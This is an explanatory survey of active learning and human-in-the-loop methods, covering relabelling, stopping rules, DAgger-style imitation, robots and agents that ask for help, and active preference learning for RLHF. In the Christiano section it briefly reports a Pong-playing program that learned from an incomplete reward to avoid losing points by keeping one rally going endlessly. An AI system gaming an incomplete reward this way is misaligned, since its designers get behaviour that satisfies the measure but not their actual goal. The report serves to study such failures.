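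Repeated labelling uses up the budget quickly. Suppose annotators identify road signs correctly 80% of the time and there are only two possible labels. With a budget of 300 labels, they can label 300 photographs once each and get about 60 wrong, or label 100 photographs three times each and get about ten wrong after a majority vote. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues against majority voting for this reason and instead uses the budget to recheck the labels that look most suspicious.

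*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) offers a rule for when to request a second label. It scores every photograph, labelled or not, by how likely its current best label is to be correct, and requests labels for the photographs with the lowest scores. The score is a weighted average of the model's prediction, the existing labels and an even split over all possible labels. The even split keeps the score low when a photograph has few labels.

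For example, suppose the model and all the annotators have equal weight and an annotator's label is right 80% of the time. The model predicts a 30 sign in all four of these photographs.

| Model's probability for 30 | Existing label | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.53 |
| 60% | None | (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.55 |
| 90% | None | (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 30 | (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.73 |

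ActiveLab would first request another label for the photograph on which the annotator and the model disagree, then a label for the uncertain new one. In practice, it gives less weight to an annotator who often disagrees with colleagues and to a model that often contradicts the consensus. The prediction for a labelled photograph must come from a copy of the model that was not trained on it, since otherwise the model might just repeat the label it had learned. ActiveLab gives lower priority to a photograph that many annotators have already disagreed about, because one more label is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

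More votes can't correct a mistake that every worker makes. In the data that Totakura and colleagues collected, all ten workers gave the wrong label to 89 of the 3,000 news stories. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such stories would have been far below one. Either the workers shared a misunderstanding or the dataset's labels were wrong, and in both cases someone has to look at the labelling rules.

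Wrong labels can be especially harmful to methods that spread labels across the data. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) points out that these methods treat each labelled example as representative of its neighbours. If the label is wrong, the whole neighbourhood still counts as covered, and the method chooses its next examples elsewhere.

### The first batch

A model's uncertainty scores are nearly useless before it has learned anything, which is called the cold-start problem. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) argues that typical examples are the better choice when labels are few, and that uncertain or atypical ones become more useful only once there are more labels. If a team can label only one photograph of each type of sign, a clear view from the front will help the model with more of the other photographs than one taken through a hedge. Ash and colleagues saw a similar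 shift, with diverse batches often doing better in early rounds and batches of uncertain examples doing better later.

The best time to switch varies by dataset. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes SelectAL, which picks a strategy by comparing both kinds with random choice.

Many experiments begin with a random batch of labeled examples, such as the 100 that Ash and colleagues used. But random or typical examples are unlikely to include a rare class. In Dasgupta's line of thin slices, a person who could point to a single "yes" would save the learner about 500 queries, because binary search could find the edges from there. Lewis and Gale gave their classifiers similar help by starting each one with three examples of its category.

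### When to stop

Most projects stop labelling when the money runs out, which can be too late. Totakura and colleagues found that adding crowdsourced labels improved a model's accuracy when they began with 50 or 100 correctly labelled news stories, but hardly changed it when they began with 500. They warn that labelling beyond a certain point may make a model worse.

In principle, labelling should continue as long as the expected gain is worth more than the labels cost. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) develops this rule. Suppose the next 300 labels cost $150 and should raise accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on a system that will read 100,000 signs. That prevents 200 errors. If each error costs 50 cents, the labels save $100 and are not worth buying, but if each costs $5, they save $1,000.

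The gain is hard to estimate. On a random test set of 1,000 photographs, a measured accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so a gain of 0.2 points would be too small to detect. A larger test set uses labels that could have gone into training.

Some stopping rules don't need a test set. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey, describes rules based on the entropy of the predictions on the pool, whether predictions still change between rounds, or whether several models agree. These signals can settle while the model is still wrong. Such a rule could have stopped Cohn and colleagues' search while their network was still missing a whole triangle. *Hitting the Target* (2021) reports the first large comparison of stopping rules and concludes that none is best for every application, because the right balance between accuracy and labelling cost differs. It also notes that a team can't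 test the rules on its own task without buying the extra labels it hoped to avoid.

### Google's ad-safety study

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a process at Google that combines several of these ideas. The task is to recognise ads that break Google's policies, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, so a random sample would contain very few examples of it.

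1. A language model that has had no training for the task, or has seen only a few examples, reads a description of clickbait and labels a large collection of ads.
2. A program groups the ads labelled "clickbait" into clusters of similar ads, and does the same separately for those labelled "benign".
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model has given different labels to similar ads and may be confused. The program looks there for pairs of ads that lie closest together but have opposite labels.
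4. Experts judge these pairs. If there are too many, the program gives priority to pairs that cover more of the collection.
5. The team randomly assigns some of the experts' labels to training and the rest to testing, retrains the model and starts again.

The pairs are informative because they lie on the model's boundary between the two labels, and diverse because they come from different parts of it. The process can still miss a new type of clickbait if the model labels every example of it benign, because no clickbait cluster would then be nearby to overlap.

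Policy experts often disagree about borderline ads, so Krause and Chang measure agreement instead of accuracy. They use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters when one label is very common. If two people each label 95% of ads benign at random, they will agree on about 90% of all ads, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. The process stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it no longer improves. In the experiments, the models always stopped improving first, after five or six rounds.

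The reduction from about 100,000 training examples to under 500 comes from comparing two quite different datasets. Crowd workers labeled the large one, and about 95% of its ads were benign. Experts labeled the small one, and about 40% of its ads broke the policy. Krause and Chang trained two small versions of Google's Gemini model on each dataset, for an easier and a harder task. The figures below measure the models' agreement with the experts, using kappa.

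| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | Under 500 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The small dataset was therefore as good for the smaller model and clearly better for the larger one. But the two datasets also differed in who labelled them and in their class balance, not only in how the ads were chosen. The crowd's labels agreed with the experts' only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.81 and 0.78. Krause and Chang do not report a model trained on a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the selection. They say the method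 needs very good labels, with a kappa above 0.8, to beat crowdsourced data reliably.

The test ads also came from the confusing pairs, so the scores measure performance on borderline cases more than on everyday traffic. The reduction in these experiments was about 220-fold to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, and the post gives no results for those.

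Experts charge more than crowd workers, so having them label fewer examples does not cut costs proportionally. For the easier task, pairs of experts judged about 650 ads for training and testing, making roughly 1,300 judgments. If the crowd gave one judgment per ad, the experts' labels cost less in total as long as each expert judgment costs less than about 77 times a crowd worker's.

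## Asking for help while acting

When a system acts, its outputs help determine its next inputs, whereas a mistake by Google's ad model has no effect on which ad it receives next. Suppose a driving network learns by copying an expert who always keeps to the middle of the lane. If one poor turn of the wheel takes the car towards the edge of the road, the network has no examples to copy, because the expert never went there. A second mistake is therefore more likely than the first.

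A person who takes the wheel at that point prevents a crash. If engineers also record what the person did and retrain the network on it, the network may handle the next similar situation alone. Many systems that ask for help use it only to avoid the immediate failure and don't learn from what the person did.

### How errors compound

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analysed how much damage this does. Suppose a task has T steps, and the network makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. The probability that the first mistake happens at any given step is about ε. In the worst case, the network gets every later step wrong too, so a first mistake at step 1 leads to T mistakes in all, one at step 2 leads to T − 1, and so on. The expected total is about ε(T + (T − 1) + … +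 1), or roughly εT²/2.

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is about five mistakes. A classifier with the same error rate would average 0.1 mistakes on 100 unrelated photographs. For an error rate ε and T steps, Ross and colleagues give the general limit as εT² and cite problems in which the total error does grow with the square of T.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

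1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings. (A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation.)
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included.
3. The expert states the right action for every situation that came up.
4. A new policy trains on all the data collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

After the last round, the engineers keep the policy that does best in a separate test. The training data now include examples from the edge of the road and show how the expert gets back from it.

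Under Ross and colleagues' assumptions, the learner does worse than the expert by at most about uTε. The learner has a chance ε of acting wrongly at each of the T steps, and u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within three steps, the bound in the example above falls from five to 0.3. On a mountain road without a barrier, one wrong action can ruin all the remaining steps, so u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

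The two error rates also differ. In the new formula, ε is the error rate of the best available policy across the situations the learners visited, which may be harder than those the expert visited. The proof assumes that the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) has a single lowest point, which is generally not true for deep networks. It also requires more rounds as T grows.

### Letting the learner call the expert

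DAgger needs the expert to label every step, which is laborious and unnatural for a person. Zhang and Cho (2016) point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them, which makes their labels worse.

Zhang and Cho's version, SafeDAgger, adds a second small network that predicts whether the driving network's steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a squared difference of 0.0025). About 22% of the first training examples exceeded this limit. When the small network predicts a larger difference, the expert takes over, and only those moments are added to the training set.

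The researchers tested this in a racing simulator, where the expert was a program with full knowledge of the other cars' positions. Before any extra training, the combination drove perfectly on the test tracks, with the expert in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds, the driving network drove perfectly alone. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly, although it trained on the same number of new examples, drawn at random from a much larger collection. But the trigger ignores braking, so it would not fire if the network steered correctly but failed to brake for a stationary lorry.

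The difference between a robot's action and the expert's is also a poor measure of danger. A robot arm can take many routes through empty space, but a few millimetres matter when it grasps something. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two triggers for requesting help, novelty and risk. Novelty is how much an ensemble of policies disagrees about the next action. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal from its current state, with later success counting for less. The supervisor sets a budget, such as requests at 1% of steps, and the program sets each threshold so that 1% of past states exceed it. The robot takes back control only when its action would be close to the supervisor's and the risk is below the median, so that it doesn't hand over again a moment later.

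In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The first two numeric columns are averages per successful training attempt.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | – | – | 24 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger (SafeDAgger with longer interventions) | 1.5 | 13 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
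| HG-DAgger (a person watches and decides) | 1.5 | 20 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Help can let a robot complete a task without making it better at working alone. A robot trained with SafeDAgger usually succeeded with a person's help, but alone it did no better than a robot that had only copied demonstrations.

ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least often but kept them busy longest. By these figures, it saves human time compared with SafeDAgger only if a person takes longer than about eight robot steps to switch attention to the robot and back. Compared with LazyDAgger, it saves time only if the switch takes longer than about 52 steps. ThriftyDAgger's robot also had more human actions to learn from, which may explain part of its success. The number of actions can't be the whole explanation, because a version without the novelty trigger received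 35 human actions per attempt and succeeded without help only 49 times.

Ten volunteers then played a card-matching game while supervising three of these robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session and the volunteers found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the next best, the figures were 5.1 and 21. ThriftyDAgger also needed fewer human actions here, 179 against 220.

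### KnowNo's sets of plausible actions

Thresholds like these don't guarantee how often the robot will succeed. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) provides such a guarantee with KnowNo, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Given a request, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo discards the improbable ones. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

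The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method based on past cases with known answers. Suppose the robot should succeed 80% of the time and the team has marked the right option for 19 past requests. The team ranks the probabilities the model gave those 19 options from highest to lowest and uses the 16th as the cut-off. If a new request comes from the same source, the probability of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in that ranking. It reaches the cut-off in 16 of them, so the robot's remaining options include the right one at least 80% of the time.

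Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41, so both pass the threshold and the robot asks which one to use. If the model gave the metal bowl 0.80 and the plastic one 0.15, the robot would put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. The guarantee allows such confident errors, as long as the robot fails on no more than 20% of requests overall.

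Exactly stated, the guarantee is that the robot completes at least the chosen share of new tasks, with 99% confidence that the past cases were not an unlucky sample. (Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter cut-off to get that confidence.) It holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it has several conditions:

- New tasks come from the same distribution as the past cases.
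- The person always answers correctly.
- The text given to the model describes the scene correctly.
- The robot can physically do what it decides to do.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo sets the cut-off using whole sequences of steps, scoring each sequence by the lowest probability the model assigned to any of its correct steps. The guarantee then covers the whole task.

The last condition failed in a real kitchen. With a target of 85%, the robot chose a right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help on 67% of all tasks. The guarantee is also an average over all tasks, including those where the robot asked for help. In principle, all the failures that an 85% target allows could occur in the 33% of tasks where the robot didn't ask, which would make it wrong on 45% of those.

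A weaker model can meet the same target by asking for help more often. GPT-3.5 also planned correctly 87% of the time, but it needed help on 86% of tasks. In another experiment, a robot sorting toy food met its 75% target for planning. It completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of tasks.

KnowNo does not retrain the model on the answers. If the same two bowls are on the counter tomorrow, the robot will ask again.

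### Paying to see a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a numerical reward after each action, and it usually sees every reward. But measuring a reward may require an expensive medical test or a person's judgment. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that lose a fixed amount from their total reward each time they choose to see one. Rewards they don't see still count toward the total, just as a drug helps a patient whether or not anyone runs the test.

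In the simplest case, a doctor repeatedly chooses among a few treatments. The best plan is to pay for tests at first and then stop for good. After a round without a test, the doctor has learned nothing new and has fewer patients left to benefit, so testing is still not worth the price.

An agent that values tests one at a time may stop testing too soon. Suppose treatment A has worked for eight patients out of ten and treatment B for five out of ten. One more success would raise B only to six out of eleven, so the agent would still choose A and would see no value in the next test of B. But twenty more tests might show that B is better. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many tests in a row could change the choice. If that takes 50 tests at $2 each, the total cost is $100. The agent keeps testing if it expects to lose more than that by settling on A now, with an adjustable factor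 for caution. In simulations this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked better across different prices.

When actions lead from one situation to another, seeing some rewards can't help the agent choose better. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) gives the example of a path that forks only at its end. The agent collects the rewards before the fork whichever branch it takes, so it should ask to see only those at the fork. If the path forks at the start, every reward along both branches matters to the choice. An agent that decided what to ask about by uncertainty alone would miss this difference, because it may know equally little about all the rewards.

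Later work covers cases where an agent can't see a reward simply by asking for it. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent has to press a button to turn monitoring on and is penalized while it stays on. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds rewards that the agent can never see and others that it sees on only 5% of attempts. Its algorithm kept trying to observe the second kind for long enough to learn from them.

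### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent that accepts a penalty each time it observes a reward still has to try an action to learn about it, which is unacceptable if the action might be fatal. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that look the same, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever. No learning method can guarantee that the agent chooses well without help, but someone who knows which door is better can tell it.

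Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor. This requires its total extra risk over the whole period to approach zero as the period gets longer. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

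Their first result is negative. In general, an agent that asks at a falling rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The second result is that both the extra risk and the rate of asking can approach zero under further assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, and the agent knows a class of policies that includes it. The class is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes.
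- The world does not choose situations too maliciously. Depending on the class, this may mean that they cannot be concentrated on a few points picked to defeat the agent.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between them.
- The agent can measure that distance.

The method runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes an action. The agent takes that action if the mentor chose it when asked about a similar situation, meaning one within a set distance of the current one. Otherwise, the agent asks for help. A medical system might treat a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray like the 3 mm spot it once asked about, but ask again about a 9 mm spot. The agent also asks at random from time to time so that the ordinary algorithm keeps learning.

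*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from staying safe to earning reward. It compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Under some earlier definitions, an agent only had to do its best after a mistake, so one behind the wrong door would have counted as perfect.

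The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps T, but the difference is often small. It grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 questions with one feature, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with 100, and a camera image has far more than 100 features. The agent starts knowing nothing and has to cover the whole space of situations with questions, so the researchers expect an initial dataset to help considerably.

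They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The proof requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is an unsolved problem, and the mentor has to be available at every step. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing, and the agent explores only where its inputs are familiar enough to rule out disaster. If every input is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to learn.

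### When language-model agents ask

Language-model agents now work for long periods without step-by-step supervision. Some stop to ask questions, but their decisions about when to ask carry no formal guarantee. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on half a million sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

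In a sample of cases where Claude stopped, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups.

These figures show that the agent asks more often as tasks get harder, but not that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect how often the agent asks. A complex task also gives an agent more chances to ask, so one that asked at random points could show the same trend.

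Researchers need to know what information was missing to judge a model's question, so several benchmarks remove part of a complete set of instructions. *LHAW* (2026) gave five leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, long tasks with details removed. The models could use a tool to ask a simulated user who had the original instructions. LHAW measured how often each model asked and how much its performance improved per question. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the models' strategies differed widely across LHAW's 285 altered tasks.

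How often an agent asks is, by itself, a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask. If half the instructions in a test are complete, an agent that always asks catches every vague one but is right about whether to ask only half the time. *CLEAT* (2026) reports both measures for an agent trained to ask. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask on 84% of all instructions. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how well they judged whether to ask. In these tests, agents could ask for clarification before answering, which is easier than noticing missing information halfway through a long task.

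The choice of question matters too. A shop owner can say which customers should get a discount, but probably not which database table to change. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to prefer questions that affect the outcome and that the user can answer. On vague software tasks, the model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

The software around a model, called a harness, also affects the result. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested combinations of models and harnesses on the same tasks with different information missing, and found that changing the harness can help one model and hurt another. A good score for asking therefore applies to the combination of model and harness. There is less evidence about when to ask during a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* points out that earlier benchmarks for long tasks don't vary when clarification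 arrives, though an answer after three hours of work on the wrong plan helps much less than the same answer at the start.

Most answers to requests for help are useful only for the task at hand. A password or one customer's taste in colours would teach a model nothing about the next customer. A correction such as "this program counts months from zero" could help in later tasks, but it changes the model only if the developer stores it with the situation that prompted it and trains on it, as ThriftyDAgger does after each attempt.

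## Requesting preference judgments and correct answers for language models

Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no single correct response. For these, developers usually show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. For a mathematics problem, they can buy the correct answer instead. A language model can produce responses far faster than people can judge them, so in both cases a person or program has to choose which judgments or answers to request.

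### From comparisons to scores

People compare two things more consistently than they score them, but one comparison carries at most one bit of information. Developers therefore use comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every response a number called its reward. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, turns the rewards of responses A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

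P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here exp(r) means e to the power r. If A has a reward of 2 and B has 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 give the same result. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

If the person does prefer A, training pushes the two rewards slightly further apart. If the person prefers B, training pushes them together nearly three times as hard, because the model had assigned that choice a low probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the finished reward model then scores a language model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

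As with a committee of classifiers, disagreement among several reward models is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If three of them give response A an 88%, 50% and 12% chance of being preferred, a person's choice will probably be more informative than if all three predict 50%.

### Christiano's games and robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this kind of disagreement to choose which questions to ask people. They trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the score. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

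The researchers trained three reward models. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. To test whether this helped, they repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs. In this test, a program labeled the pairs using the true score, which allowed several runs of each version. On some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement made the results worse.

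Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and said that a better one would estimate how useful each answer would be. For example, the reward models might disagree about two clips of a robot lying on its back in different positions, but the answer would hardly help the robot learn to run.

The timing of the questions mattered a great deal. In another version, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, while the programs were still acting almost at random, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the same rally going endlessly. As a program improves, it reaches situations that the early comparisons didn't cover, much like a car that drifts away from the expert's lane.

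### Google DeepMind's online method

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied both ideas to a language model. They started with a version of Google's Gemma that has nine billion parameters and had not yet been through RLHF. Their method repeats five steps:

1. Generate responses. The language model writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs.
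2. Estimate the uncertainty. The reward model consists of one large network with 100 small networks attached, each with different random starting values. Together they give 100 estimates of the probability that one response in a pair would win.
3. Pick a pair. For each prompt, the program selects the pair whose 100 estimates have the highest variance.
4. Ask. The annotator chooses between the two responses.
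5. Update. The 64 choices train the reward model, which immediately trains the language model. The updated language model then answers the next 64 prompts.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which disagree, so a preference between them would be informative.

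Models trained with earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get rapidly worse. In this method, the training signal for a response is its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues found that adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the decline.

The method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the annotator would prefer the trained model's response to the original Gemma's. In offline RLHF, the original Gemma wrote all the responses before any training on preferences began.

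The tenfold saving combines the effects of online training and query choice. To separate them, the researchers also ran an online version that picked two of the sixteen responses at random. It did much better than offline training, so part of the saving doesn't depend on which pairs the program selects. The full method did better still, and since the two versions differ mainly in how they pick pairs, this further gain is good evidence for choosing by uncertainty. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work reported two- to fivefold savings.

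The experiment used another reward model as the annotator instead of people. This model was based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. For each pair, it calculated a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and used it to draw a choice at random. It also determined the final win rates. The experiment therefore shows that the method quickly learns the preferences of this simulator.

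The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million choices matching a billion offline. It extrapolates this from curves fitted to the win rates, though the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts. The projection is very sensitive to the shape of the curves. It takes the new method from 20,000 choices to a million, a 50-fold increase, and offline training from 200,000 to a billion, a 5,000-fold increase. On these figures, a tenfold increase for the new method matches about a 150-fold increase for offline training. If it matched only a 100-fold increase, the saving at a million choices would be 500-fold.

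### Close calls or clear differences

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that choosing pairs by high variance can waste labels on pairs whose winner is already known. Suppose a reward model estimates that A beats B by 3 points, give or take 2, and that C beats D by 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate has higher variance, but A wins anywhere in its range. The second range runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so D might be the better response.

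Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and picks the pair with the highest result. That gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the program asks about C and D. The saving can be large. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a true difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. A rule that looks only at the margin of error spreads its questions almost evenly until it has settled the hardest pair, which takes on the order of 10,000 labels. The new rule stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs on the order of 200. (Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.)

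Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's public collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses. They trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a fixed Gemma model and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection and the other methods they tried. A standard statistical design that reduces overall uncertainty did well early but improved little after that. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated difference, started slowly but nearly caught up.

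Settling close calls may not be worth the effort, though, because a user would hardly notice if the model got one wrong. With a difference of 0.1, people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, and it takes roughly 1,500 judgments to distinguish that from 50% with reasonable confidence.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach, introducing two methods that favour pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality. Language models trained on the resulting datasets performed as well as, or better than, models trained on datasets built without active selection, with as little as a sixth of the annotated data.

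The two papers have different goals, which may explain the conflict. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, so they request judgments on the pairs it can't yet rank. Melikidze and colleagues want examples for training the language model itself. A good response next to a clearly bad one shows what to imitate and what to avoid, even if it was predictable which one would be preferred. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model.

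Simpler rules use the language model's own uncertainty. *CoAct* (2026) describes a method from 2024 that first selects the prompts on which the model's predictions have the highest entropy, then generates pairs of responses and keeps the pairs whose winner is least certain. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a similar two-stage method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method had little or no advantage over random selection with the same budget. A strong language model's responses may already be varied and relevant enough that almost any pair is useful.

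### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Training 100 separate reward models with nine billion parameters each would be far too expensive. Asghari and colleagues' 100 small networks share one large network, so they add less than 5% to its size. One can also estimate uncertainty from a single network.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, train one reward model and then examine only its last layer, which has about 512 parameters. They calculate how quickly the training error rises as these parameters move away from their trained values. If a parameter can change a lot without worsening the fit, the data have not yet determined its value precisely. This method, called a Laplace approximation, yields a range of plausible reward models from a single training run.

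In a test with a 70-million-parameter language model and 1,400 comparisons, the best setting of the method predicted 59.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 56.1% for randomly sampled pairs and 50% for guessing. With 3,500 comparisons, the scores were 63.5% and 54.9%, but that was a single run. Random sampling scored lower with more data, which suggests that much of the difference is noise. The annotator was again a reward model, and Cercola and colleagues list tests with human raters as a next step.

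*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) relies on the finding that training changes a network mostly along a small number of directions. The method identifies 200 such directions in a short warm-up and tracks uncertainty only along those. Each new answer updates the estimate directly, whereas an ensemble has to retrain on all earlier answers too. The method was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. On twelve simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each, it predicted preferences at least as well as the four alternatives. However, the reward models were very small, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the method works for reward models the size of a large language model.

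They also compared rules for choosing questions, including information gain (the measure behind BALD), entropy and disagreement. Disagreement here meant a split vote, which ignores how confident each model is. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five ways of estimating uncertainty. This fits the mixed results of 2017.

### When annotators disagree

A simulated annotator is cheap, and researchers can repeat an experiment with it as often as they like. Christiano and colleagues compared one with real people. On the robot tasks, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones. On most of the games, a set of human answers often worked about as well as a simulated set 40% smaller. The researchers suggest that contractors made mistakes, judged by different standards and worked at uneven speeds. But human answers worked better than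 simulated ones on a few tasks. In a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game's score rewarded only the overtaking itself.

Lasting disagreement between people is harder to handle than mistakes in their judgments. The basic Bradley–Terry model gives each response one reward, whoever is judging. Suppose 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The reward model will score short answers about 0.4 points higher, as if everyone mildly preferred them. A language model trained to maximize this reward may then give everyone short answers.

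More comparisons won't correct this. With enough of them, every reward model in an ensemble predicts 60%, the variance falls to almost nothing, and the program stops requesting comparisons. It treats the split as noise, though it could predict each person's choice perfectly if the data identified who was answering.

Asghari and colleagues' simulator draws every choice from a single set of probabilities. Its choices can be inconsistent, but it can't represent one group that consistently disagrees with another, so it could not reveal this problem. Zhou and Biyik designed their method mainly for a single annotator. When they tried labels from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods predicted the labels well, and they attribute this to differences in people's preferences.

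One response is to choose the annotator as well as the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes methods that query the people whose expertise should be most useful, including one that selects conversations and annotators together. This makes sense for a question about drug doses, which a pharmacist can answer better than most people. It doesn't help with the length of answers, because nobody is an expert on what other people like. One annotator is enough for an assistant that serves only that person, but the developer of a public system has to decide whose preferences count and can't use an acquisition score to do so.

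### Buying correct answers with CARE

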